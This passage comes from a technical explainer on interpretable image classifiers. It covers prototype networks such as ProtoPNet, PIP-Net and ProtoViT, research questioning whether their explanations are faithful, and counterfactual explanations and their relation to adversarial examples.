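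Suppose the first prototype is a red chest and the next one on the right branch is a black stripe near the eye. A query at distance 0.1 from the first and 2 from the second goes right with a weight of 0.90, then left with a weight of 0.86. The branch for birds with a red chest and no eye stripe receives the product of these weights, about 0.78. Each end point of the tree holds a probability for every class, and the network averages these probabilities using the product of the weights along each path. A ProtoTree can therefore use the absence of a part as evidence, which ProtoPNet's third training stage discourages.

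The tree for CUB started with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues removed branches whose end points gave almost equal probabilities to all species, which left about 202 prototypes. Neither this pruning nor projection noticeably changed the accuracy of 82.2%. Projection had little effect because the learned prototypes were already very close to real patches. The full tree sends every query down every branch, but following only the most probable path gave the same answer for 99.9% of test images. That path involves about eight comparisons, few enough for a person to check.

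One branching point used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern. Terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water behind them, so the leaf was a shortcut, which the tree made visible. Some prototypes near the top of the tree were harder to interpret. Nauta and colleagues suggest that this is because a single patch there has to divide many species into two groups.

### Prototypes with a single meaning

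Reducing the number of prototypes can also leave one prototype matching parts that look nothing alike, because the training methods of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use only class labels and can give such parts similar vectors. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with clip art in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network could classify the pictures correctly with one prototype that matches both, but someone shown the sun as the prototype would not learn that a dog has the same effect.

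PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels. For every patch, it outputs one number per prototype, and these numbers add up to 1. The training algorithm alters each image in two ways that should not matter to a person. If a patch has the outputs *z′* in one version and *z″* in the other, its loss is −log(*z′* · *z″*). With two prototypes, the loss is 0.20 if both versions give (0.9, 0.1), and 1.71 if the second gives (0.1, 0.9) instead. Assigning every patch to the same prototype would also make this loss low, so another term rewards using each prototype at least once in every batch of images.

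The network then learns the classes using a final layer whose weights are never negative and mostly become zero. With a ConvNeXt-tiny backbone, an average prediction on CUB involved about ten prototypes, four of them for the predicted species. A query that matches no prototype gets scores near zero for all classes, so PIP-Net can withhold a prediction. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a network trained on cats and dogs. A threshold that accepted 95% of pet photographs also accepted 0.9% of car and 12.9% of bird photographs.

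Each prototype in PIP-Net is one of the network's outputs, and there is no projection step. The user sees the training patches that activate the prototype most strongly. These patches illustrate what the output responds to, but the network does not compare the query with any of them, so "this looks like that" describes PIP-Net less literally than it describes ProtoPNet.

Nauta and colleagues tested whether each prototype has one meaning by checking how often its ten best-matching patches contained the same part of a bird. On test images, the average was 93% for PIP-Net, 46% for ProtoPNet and 14% for ProtoTree. But PIP-Net used a newer backbone than the other two. With a ResNet, it scored 65%, so the backbone seems to account for much of the improvement.

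Even so, *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter conceptually unclear PIP-Net prototypes. It introduces YoursProtoP, a version of PIP-Net that interactively adapts its prototypes to an individual user. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of several prototypes repeating the same concept, which is the opposite of the sun-and-dog problem.

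### Flexible parts and vision transformers

A rectangular patch can contain several features and may fit a bird's head poorly when the bird turns. Ma and colleagues' ProtoViT builds each prototype from up to four smaller pieces that can move relative to one another. Its backbone is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and uses attention to exchange information among them.

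ProtoViT compares a prototype with a query image by matching each piece of the prototype to a patch of the image. It first pairs the piece and patch with the highest cosine similarity. It then removes both and pairs the most similar remaining piece and patch, considering only patches next to the previous one, and repeats this until every piece has a patch. The prototype's score is the sum of the pairs' similarities.

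Some parts need fewer than four pieces. The network learns which pieces to drop, and a term in the loss penalises pieces of one prototype that are unlike each other. The network then rescales the sum of the similarities so that prototypes with fewer pieces are not at a disadvantage. For example, if three remaining pieces have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their sum of 2.4 becomes 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2.

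ProtoViT keeps the projection step, which an earlier transformer design, ProtoPFormer, had left out because projection reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues suspect that ProtoPFormer's prototypes were too far from any real patch, and object that without projection its prototypes have no well-defined picture. In ProtoViT, each vector belongs to a particular square of the image, so the prototype can be drawn without enlarging a coarse map.

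Attention can still bring information from the rest of the image into that square. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) avoids this by encoding each part in isolation. Its network divides each bird into six parts and has one prototype for each part of each species, or 1,200 for CUB. Of the five training parts nearest to each prototype, 99.2% belonged to that prototype's species. This figure shows that the prototypes are specific to their species, while the isolated encoding ensures that nothing outside the part influences the match.

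### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

The table compares prototype networks with ordinary networks that have the same kind of backbone. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Design | Backbone | Images | Prototype network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' autoencoder | small convolutional network | handwritten digits | 99.2 | 99.2 |
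| Li and colleagues' autoencoder | small convolutional network | cars, by angle | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | birds, cropped | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | birds, cropped | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161 | birds, cropped | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | birds, uncropped | 81.1 | 78.7 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | birds, uncropped | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 158 varied classes | 85 | 91 |
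| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small | birds | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small | cars, by model | 91.8 | 90.1 |

These networks do not consistently lose accuracy. The largest gap is PIP-Net's six points on the varied classes, where Nauta and colleagues had not tuned the network for accuracy. ProtoViT was more accurate than the ordinary transformers, although Ma and colleagues took the results for those transformers from an earlier paper instead of training them under the same conditions.

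Comparisons among prototype networks can mislead because the backbones differ. The ProtoTree paper reports 82.2% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. But that ProtoPNet used a ResNet-34, while ProtoTree used a larger ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) lists a ProtoPNet with the larger backbone at 81.1%, which reduces ProtoTree's advantage from three points to about one.

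The same paper tested how much of the later progress came from new designs. It kept the rigid prototypes of the original ProtoPNet but replaced the distance with cosine similarity and systematically tuned the training settings. On uncropped birds with the ResNet-50, the version chosen on separate validation images reached 86.4%, the same figure the paper lists for Deformable ProtoPNet, an earlier design with movable pieces. Cosine similarity also tended to do better than distance on all six backbones. So some of the gains that researchers had credited to new kinds of prototype probably came from the similarity measure and better tuning.

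Networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how clear their prototypes are. *This Looks Better than That* combines three properties into a prototype score: how few prototypes a network uses, how little they react to noise, and how consistently they match the same part. Tuning a ResNet-50 for both this score and accuracy raised the score from 67.6 to 81.4, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

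Most of these results come from images of birds and cars, where the classes share the same basic parts. *ProtoQuant* (2026) extends the approach to ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories of very different things. It quantises the prototypical parts, restricting them to a limited set of values.

### From a full score to a short explanation

A ProtoPNet's prediction depends on all its prototypes, but the explanation shown to users normally includes only the few that match best. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that two images can have the same explanation of this kind and still get different predictions. One of the paper's remedies is to add prototypes to the explanation, in descending order of similarity, until they guarantee the prediction.

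Suppose the user in the earlier example knows the weights but sees only the best match, the similarity of 2.40 for class A. The other two similarities could be anything from 0 to 2.40. If A's second prototype had a similarity of 0 and B's had 2.40, the two classes would tie, so the explanation does not quite guarantee A. Once the user also sees the similarity of 0.69, B's prototype can have at most that similarity and A must win by at least 3.6 points, so two prototypes are enough to guarantee A. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends other parts of the method, which rely on distances between prototypes, to networks that use cosine similarity or probability distributions.

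Medical researchers have adopted prototypes quickly, though often for reasons other than explanation, such as learning from few labelled images. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 486 studies in medical imaging, and the annual number rose from 42 in 2023 to 129 in 2025. Of the 101 papers they examined closely, only 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

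## Whether the displayed prototypes explain the prediction

The main argument for prototype networks is that the comparison they display is part of the computation. Chen and colleagues object to prototypes that play no part in a model's calculations, because explanations based on them are not always faithful to its decisions. In ProtoPNet, each similarity is a term in the sum that produces the class score. Chen and colleagues also found that the image patches closest to each prototype, across the whole dataset, generally showed the same thing. For one prototype they were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers.

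This argument applies to the prototype's vector, but people see a picture, which is not used in the calculation. Projection ensures that the displayed patch produces the prototype's vector, but the viewer still has to work out from the patch which features the vector encodes.

### When people and the network disagree about similarity

For "this looks like that" to be informative, the network should score two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both directions of this requirement in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using ProtoPNets trained on CUB bird photographs.

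In the first experiment, they started with a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a prototype of a bird's head matching the head of the bird in the photograph. They then searched for a slight change to the pixels that would move the match somewhere else, by maximising the prototype's average similarity at the new place minus its average similarity at the old one. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly.

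The altered photographs are adversarial examples designed to change the explanation rather than the predicted class. The network did compute a high similarity at the stomach, and this similarity contributed to the score. But a viewer would be wrong to assume that a strong match with a head prototype means the matched region shows a head. Because the noise was designed to cause this mismatch, the experiment shows that such mismatches are possible, not that they are common in ordinary photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues do not find this result very surprising.

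In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used ordinary JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. They saved the images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, left the images of the other 100 species alone, and trained new networks on the mixture. People barely notice the traces that compression leaves, but a network could use them to tell which half of the species a bird belonged to. The researchers then took compressed test images that the network had classified correctly, noted the best-matching prototype for each, and gave the network the uncompressed version. The similarity to that prototype dropped sharply, and accuracy fell too.

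The networks had therefore learned to use the compression traces as a shortcut. A viewer would have seen part of a bird next to a similar part of another bird, with no sign that compression had affected the match. This could easily happen in practice if a dataset combines images from several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, because most people would notice a bird's head matched to a stomach but might miss a similar mistake in a scan.

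They found that data augmentation and adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed images) made ProtoPNets more robust but less accurate. Randomly compressing images of every species would presumably also have removed this shortcut, but only a developer who already suspected the shortcut would think to do that.

### Pixels outside the highlighted region

ProtoPNet marks a match with a rectangle, but pixels outside the rectangle can also affect the match, though viewers naturally assume otherwise. This is because a convolutional network computes each vector from a group of neighbouring vectors in the layer below. With filters three positions wide, a vector depends on 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second and 7 by 7 in the third. The area grows much faster if the network also reduces the resolution between layers. In VGG-19, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, each vector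 in the final 7 by 7 grid can depend on an area 268 pixels wide, while the photograph is only 224 pixels wide. The vector in the middle of the grid can therefore depend on every pixel, even though its position corresponds to a square of only 32 by 32 pixels.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, set out to measure this dependence. They define spatial misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that one can cause by altering only pixels outside the highlighted region:

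Δ = max ‖*s(x)* − *s(x̄)*‖

Here *s* is the similarity map, and *x̄* can be any image that differs from *x* only outside the region. If Δ is zero, the surroundings have no effect on the match.

Their benchmark estimates the problem by searching for a harmful alteration. For each test photograph, it finds the prototype with the strongest match and draws a box around the highest 10% of its similarity values. It then changes pixels outside the box to weaken the match as much as possible, within a limit on the total change. The results are summarised by four measures:

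- Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where the overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If a box of 60 by 60 pixels moved 30 pixels to the right, the overlap would be 1,800/5,400, so the location change would be 0.67.
- Activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's highest similarity. In one of the paper's examples it was 75%, although nothing inside the original box had changed.
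- Rank change is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original one.
- Accuracy change is the difference in accuracy between the original and altered photographs.

Like the experiment with the bird's stomach, this is a worst-case test. It shows how much the surroundings can affect a match, but a natural background may have a much smaller effect.

One remedy is to draw the region more accurately than ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity map does. According to *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), Xu-Darme and colleagues evaluated the faithfulness of various ways of drawing the patches for both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Le and colleagues describe a method by Gautam and colleagues that traces a prototype's similarity back through the layers to individual pixels. If the match depends on half the photograph, an accurate map should show that, though the highlighted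 area will no longer correspond to a distinct part of the bird.

Another remedy is to make the network itself more local. Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. They report that these measures reduce misalignment in existing prototype networks. Le and colleagues' Proto-BagNet, a network for retinal scans, uses a backbone whose vectors can each depend only on a small, fixed area of the image. This guarantees locality more firmly, but the network can't use the wider context to interpret a patch.

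None of these remedies would have exposed the compression shortcut, because compression leaves traces inside the rectangle as well as outside it.

### Bird species explained with car parts

Even if the rectangle is in the right place, the same picture could stand for many different features. Baniecki and Biecek demonstrated this by replacing the prototypes of bird classifiers with parts of cars. They trained ProtoViT networks on CUB, then ran photographs of cars through the trained encoder. They replaced each bird prototype with the encoding of the most similar car part and adjusted the last layer's weights to suit the new prototypes. They repeated the experiment with photographs of 13 bird species not in CUB.

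The table shows the percentage of CUB test photographs that the networks classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Backbone | Original prototypes | Parts of other bird species | Parts of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

With the first backbone, using car parts as prototypes lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points and worked as well as using parts of unfamiliar birds. With the smallest backbone, accuracy fell by 6.7 points. The resulting explanations look absurd. One network recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. It recognised lazuli buntings, which have blue feathers, because they resembled blue parts of cars.

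In Baniecki and Biecek's main experiment, the displayed pictures changed far more than the computation did. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that prototype networks are inherently uninterpretable. The algorithm chose car parts whose vectors were close to those of the original prototypes, so the networks went on comparing birds with similar vectors, and the adjusted last layer could make up for some of the remaining differences. Baniecki and Biecek also ran a simpler version, in which they assigned the car photographs to bird species at random and used them for projection during training. This limited the choice of car parts for each prototype, and accuracy was only 69% to 77%.

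The result therefore shows that a picture does not determine what its vector encodes. If a black wing and a black car door have similar vectors, a viewer who sees only the wing cannot tell whether the network is responding to a wing, a dark surface or a straight edge. The wing did produce the prototype's vector, so the original picture is not false, and in photographs that contain birds and no cars, a strong match might still reliably indicate a wing. Similar accuracy also does not show that the altered networks classify each photograph for the same reasons as the originals.

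The experiment weakens Chen and colleagues' evidence that the patches nearest to a prototype share a meaning. All of their patches came from photographs of birds, so a prototype that encodes mainly blackness could still retrieve only wings. Searching a wider range of images would be a better test. When Baniecki and Biecek did this for one of their networks, a prototype that matched black wings also matched black car doors, and another matched orange parts of both birds and cars. They warn that these interpretations are guesses too, because people readily see the resemblance they expect.

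PIP-Net has no projection step, so this substitution can't happen there, but its users face much the same problem when they infer a prototype's meaning from a set of patches.

### How many matches guarantee a prediction

Someone who understood every prototype perfectly could still be misled by seeing only the strongest matches. Soria and colleagues give an example with two species of penguin and five prototypes. The columns for the two photographs show how similar each photograph is to each prototype.

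| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first photograph scores 47 for emperor penguin and 115 for royal penguin, so the network predicts royal. The second scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so it predicts emperor. But the strongest match in both is the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8, so an explanation that showed only this match would be the same for both photographs.

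Abductive latent explanations are designed to rule this out. Such an explanation is a set of facts about an input's latent representation such that every input for which those facts hold gets the same class. For the first photograph, adding the second-strongest match, the emperor's neck patch with a similarity of 3, is enough to guarantee the prediction. The three remaining similarities can then be at most 3. In the worst case, the royal penguin gets 95 points, 80 from its beak and 15 from the belly, while the emperor gets at most 81. A list of reasons for "royal" would normally leave out the added fact that the photograph only weakly matched a feature of the other species.

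Besides adding prototypes in order of similarity, Soria and colleagues use the distances between prototypes to limit the similarities that the explanation does not mention. For a patch *z* and prototypes *p* and *q*, the triangle inequality gives

|*d(p, q)* − *d(z, p)*| ≤ *d(z, q)* ≤ *d(p, q)* + *d(z, p)*

If *z* is at distance 1 from *p*, and *p* and *q* are 5 apart, then *z* must be at least 4 from *q*. In ProtoPNet, its similarity to *q* is then at most log(17/16), or about 0.06. Reporting one close match can therefore rule out strong matches between the same patch and many other prototypes. Another method combines several reported distances to narrow down where the patch's vector can be. After finding enough facts, both methods remove any that are unnecessary.

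For real networks, the guaranteed explanations are much longer than the usual ones. When Soria and colleagues added prototypes in order of similarity, correctly classified photographs needed an average of 12 prototypes for models of car, 68 for breeds of pet and 217 for species of bird. Ten were enough on average only for handwritten digits. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes, with an average of 352 for birds. With the triangle inequality, explaining a misclassified bird took all 98,000 pairs of 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes. Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

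The number of prototypes needed to explain a prediction depends heavily on the network's design. In their 2026 extension, Soria and colleagues compared five designs on CUB, again adding prototypes in order of similarity. The average explanation needed 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet, 95 for a version with probability distributions as prototypes, and 67 for ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes. It needed 58 for TesNet, which uses cosine similarity, and 18 for PIP-Net. All five networks were between 81% and 87% accurate.

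PIP-Net's explanations are short partly because its sparse, non-negative final layer lets few prototypes affect any one class. Its outputs for each patch also add up to 1, so an output of 0.9 for one prototype leaves only 0.1 for all the others. Soria and colleagues therefore recommend sparse, non-negative final layers for networks that need guaranteed explanations. Removing redundant prototypes after training would also shorten the explanations. PIP-Net still needed at least 103 prototypes on average for a dataset of flowers. The distance-based methods ran out of time on the bird dataset for TesNet and the probabilistic network.

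Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations from their networks are misleading. That is true by a strict standard, which requires an explanation to guarantee the prediction for every combination of similarities that the stated facts allow. Some of those combinations, such as a bird with the features of ten species, may never occur in a real photograph. A short explanation could therefore point to the right class for almost every real image and still fail to meet the standard. The guarantee also concerns only the prototypes' vectors, so an explanation can pass even if viewers misunderstand every picture in it.

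### Testing the explanations

*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoScore, a benchmark that automatically rates prototype networks, mainly on time series such as heartbeats. ProtoScore averages nine measures, including the number of prototypes and how much the explanation changes when noise is added to the input. It does not test whether an explanation covers the network's full reasoning, because Monke and colleagues consider this guaranteed when the prototypes are built into the model.

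The measure closest to faithfulness is called correctness. A decoder turns each input's prototype back into an input, which the network then classifies. Correctness is the share of original inputs that get the same class as their decoded prototype. Three networks scored a perfect 1.00 on a dataset of normal and abnormal heartbeats, but they scored 0 on a measure of how well the prototypes represent the data, because every prototype was too far from the centre of its cluster. Correctness tests validity rather than faithfulness, so a network that relied on a recording artefact could also get a perfect score if its prototypes decoded to inputs of the right class.

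More direct tests are rare, at least in medical imaging. Le and colleagues' survey includes 26 papers that explain predictions by showing parts of images (20 papers) or whole cases (6 papers). Only four of the 26 test faithfulness. The other 22 show a few hand-picked images, compare heat maps with lesions marked by experts, or report scores for the prototypes themselves. Le and colleagues chose the 101 papers they examined closely partly because the designs were new, so these proportions may not hold for routine medical applications.

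They propose testing explanations at five levels:

1. Switch off the prototypes. This applies only to networks that also use information which bypasses the prototypes. If the prediction stays the same, the prototypes did not drive it.
2. Remove the highlighted region from the image, and check that the prototype's similarity falls.
3. Remove a prototype, and check that the prediction changes.
4. Ask medical experts whether the prototype shows something clinically meaningful.
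5. Check whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

The second and third levels test faithfulness. At the second level, Gautam and colleagues replaced the pixels of chest X-rays that their map marked as unimportant, then checked the prototype's similarity. The other three studies tested the third level. Wei and colleagues removed parts of brain scans, starting with the most important. Djoumessi and colleagues kept only the patches most similar to the prototypes. Nauta and colleagues added artefacts to images and switched off individual prototypes. No study tested both levels, so none tested the whole path from the highlighted region through the prototype to the prediction. Only one of the 101 papers compared clinicians' decisions with and without explanations.

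The third test can be hard to interpret. If several prototypes encode nearly the same feature, removing one may not change the prediction, even if that feature was decisive. Baniecki and Biecek found such redundancy in their altered ProtoViT, so removing similar prototypes together may be more informative.

The compression shortcut could go undetected at the first four levels. Removing the highlighted bird part would also remove the compression traces inside it, so the similarity would fall. Removing the prototype could change the prediction, and an expert would see a sensible part of a bird. Adding or removing the suspected artefact while leaving the rest of the image unchanged would expose the shortcut. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with compression, and Nauta and colleagues did it with medical images. Le and colleagues suggest a controlled version, in which researchers train a network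 on images with a known artificial marker, then measure how often the prototypes respond to the marker and how accurate the network is without it.

If a prototype represents an artefact, developers can set its weights to zero, as Nauta and colleagues did with PIP-Net. They can also try to prevent the problem during training. A mammography network by Barnett and colleagues uses experts' outlines of lesions to penalise prototypes that respond to healthy tissue. Both approaches work best when the artefact is separate from the real feature. In the compression experiment, the same prototype seems to have responded to both the bird and the compression traces, so switching it off would also have discarded useful information about the bird.

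## Changing the input directly until the decision changes

Developers have to design and train a prototype network with its explanations in mind, and a stored case from another class usually differs from the query in many ways. Another approach works with ordinary classifiers. An algorithm changes the query's numbers until the classifier's decision changes, and the difference between the original and changed queries is the explanation.

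### The search as an optimisation problem

During training, an algorithm keeps the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse to find a counterfactual: they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for the *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*

In this formula, *f(x′)* is the classifier's numerical score rather than a class, and *y′* is the counterfactual's target score, such as the threshold for approving a loan. The squared term grows as the score gets further from the target, and *d(x, x′)* grows as the counterfactual gets further from the query. The weight *λ* sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance. The algorithm solves for *x′* with a modest *λ*, raises *λ*, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because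 a single search can get stuck at a poor solution. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

Suppose a lender's classifier takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, computes the score 2*a* + *b*, and approves anyone who scores at least 6. The query (1, 2) scores 4. If *d* is the squared straight-line distance, the best *x′* for *λ* = 1 is (1.67, 2.33), which scores 5.67, still below 6. With *λ* = 10 the score rises to 5.96. As *λ* grows, the solution approaches (1.8, 2.4), the point on the decision boundary nearest the query.

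That point is the nearest only by straight-line distance. If *d* is the sum of the absolute changes, also called the L1 distance, then (1.8, 2.4) is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 away, while (2, 2) is only 1 away. Straight-line distance gives the explanation "*a* should have been 0.8 higher and *b* 0.4 higher", and L1 distance gives "*a* should have been 1 higher". Both explanations are true of the same decision. L1 distance tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes it easier to describe.

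Wachter and colleagues recommend an L1 distance that divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data. If this deviation is 1 for *a* and 3 for *b*, raising *b* by 2 gives a distance of 0.67, while raising *a* by 1 still gives a distance of 1. The explanation would then be that *b* should have been 2 higher, with no mention of *a*.

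They show how much the choice of distance matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. For each student, the search looked for changes that would bring the predicted grade to the average. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with an impossible grade average of 8.4 and almost the same exam score. The recommended distance gave one with the same grade average and an exam score of 34.9.

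The search also set race to values such as 0.3, although the dataset records it only as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race held at each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the original input. For both Black students in their table, the counterfactual then changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the features on which a decision depends.

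### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

Doctors often mention missing symptoms when they explain a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Explanations based on the Missing*, which introduces the Contrastive Explanations Method. The method looks for two things:

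- A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough, on its own, for the classifier to give the same answer.
- A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the answer, and so must be absent for the answer to stand.

For a white handwritten digit on a black background, the pertinent positive is some of the existing ink and the pertinent negative is extra ink. Adding a pertinent negative to the query therefore produces a counterfactual, with the restriction that nothing may be removed.

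To find a pertinent negative for an image *x*, the method searches for the addition *δ* that minimises

*c* · max{*s*₀ − *s*₁, −*κ*} + *β*‖*δ*‖₁ + ‖*δ*‖₂² + *γ*‖(*x* + *δ*) − AE(*x* + *δ*)‖₂²

The first term rewards a change of class. After the addition, *s*₀ is the score of the original class and *s*₁ is the highest score of any other class. Suppose an image of a 3 scores 8 as a 3 and 6 as a 5, so the difference *s*₀ − *s*₁ is 2. If an extra stroke changes these scores to 7 and 9, the difference becomes −2. With *κ* = 1, the term cannot fall below −1, so pushing the image further into the new class brings no extra reward.

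The next two terms keep the addition small and sparse. The sum of absolute changes, ‖*δ*‖₁, favours changing few pixels, and the sum of squares discourages very large changes to any pixel. At each step, the algorithm moves *δ* in a direction that improves the other terms. It then shrinks each pixel's change by *β*, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than *β*. With *β* = 0.1, changes of 0.05 and 0.3 become 0 and 0.2. Finally, it discards any change that would remove ink.

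The last term uses an autoencoder, written AE, which Dhurandhar and colleagues trained on digits. An autoencoder accurately reproduces images like those it was trained on but does poorly on unfamiliar ones, so a large difference between the altered image and its reconstruction suggests that the image is far from the data manifold, the region where realistic images lie. The search for a pertinent positive uses a similar formula, but *δ* is now a piece of the original ink, and the classifier must assign this piece alone to the original class.

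Dhurandhar and colleagues applied the method to a network that classified 99.4% of test digits correctly. For one 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. A horizontal line also turned a 4 into a 9. Without the autoencoder, a small part of the tail was enough for the network to recognise a 2. Adding the autoencoder made the pertinent positive look more like a 2, with a thicker tail and more of the curve.

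The fuller picture is easier to read, but it may be a worse guide to the network. The network was equally confident about the smaller fragment, which shows how little ink it needs to answer "2". The autoencoder term added the extra ink because digits normally have it.

All the pertinent positives kept the original class and all the pertinent negatives changed it, on the digits and on two other datasets. Experts judged explanations for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by risk of fraud, and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. But agreement with experts is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a network can reach a sensible answer for reasons an expert would not share. On the third dataset, of brain activity, Dhurandhar and colleagues treated the explanations' agreement with earlier research on autism as support for the method, even though the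 network they were explaining was right only about 61% of the time.

### Why the same search produces adversarial examples

The strokes added to the digits look like parts of digits, but with an ordinary classifier of colour photographs, an unrestricted search usually finds changes that don't look like parts of objects. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows a failed search that produced an adversarial example. The search had added only fine-grained noise, yet the classifier became very confident of the target class.

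One reason is the number of input values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain the arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and a classifier multiplies them by weights with an average absolute size of 0.001 and adds up the results. Now change every value by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change is hard to see, but all of them push the score in the same direction, and together they move it by

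0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.5

If the logistic function converts the score into a probability, this is enough to raise the probability from 32% to 68%. Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because the increases and decreases in the score would cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, the noise would typically move the score by about 0.004. Changing both inputs of the lender's two-feature classifier by 0.01 moves its score by at most 0.03. A search that favours small changes will therefore find these coordinated changes in a photograph long before it turns one object into another.

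Goodfellow and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks. They changed the decision of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by altering each value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The sum above explains how such small changes can alter a decision, but the explanation may be incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones, the opposite of what the explanation assumes.

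In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) point out that searching for an adversarial example and searching for a counterfactual are formally the same problem. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods of both kinds are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

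Wachter and colleagues had already called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they gave two reasons why it might not explain anything. Researchers mostly generate such examples using distance measures that spread the change over many pixels, and the resulting images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world.

Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Su and colleagues had changed the decisions of image classifiers by altering a single pixel. That change is visible and as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing. Other researchers had printed adversarial images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the classifiers still misclassified them, so such images can exist in the actual world. Browne and Swift think the difference is instead in what the inputs mean. People understand a higher income but see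 no meaning in a slightly brighter pixel, so the same calculation explains a loan decision but not a photograph's class.

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) replies that meaningful features allow deception too. For example, an applicant could get a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. He argues that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A perfect digit classifier would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn as a 9, but no adversarial examples. This distinction separates the two concepts but doesn't determine which altered images make good explanations. If a skin-cancer classifier relied on hair, the best explanation might be an image with the hair removed, which the classifier then misdiagnoses.

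One view is that an imperceptible change fails as an explanation, because people cannot see what changed and, even if they could, the change might not be typical of how the classifier behaves. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that a search for the smallest change can exploit local irregularities in the classifier that are poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In the terms used earlier, the example is valid but lacks generality.

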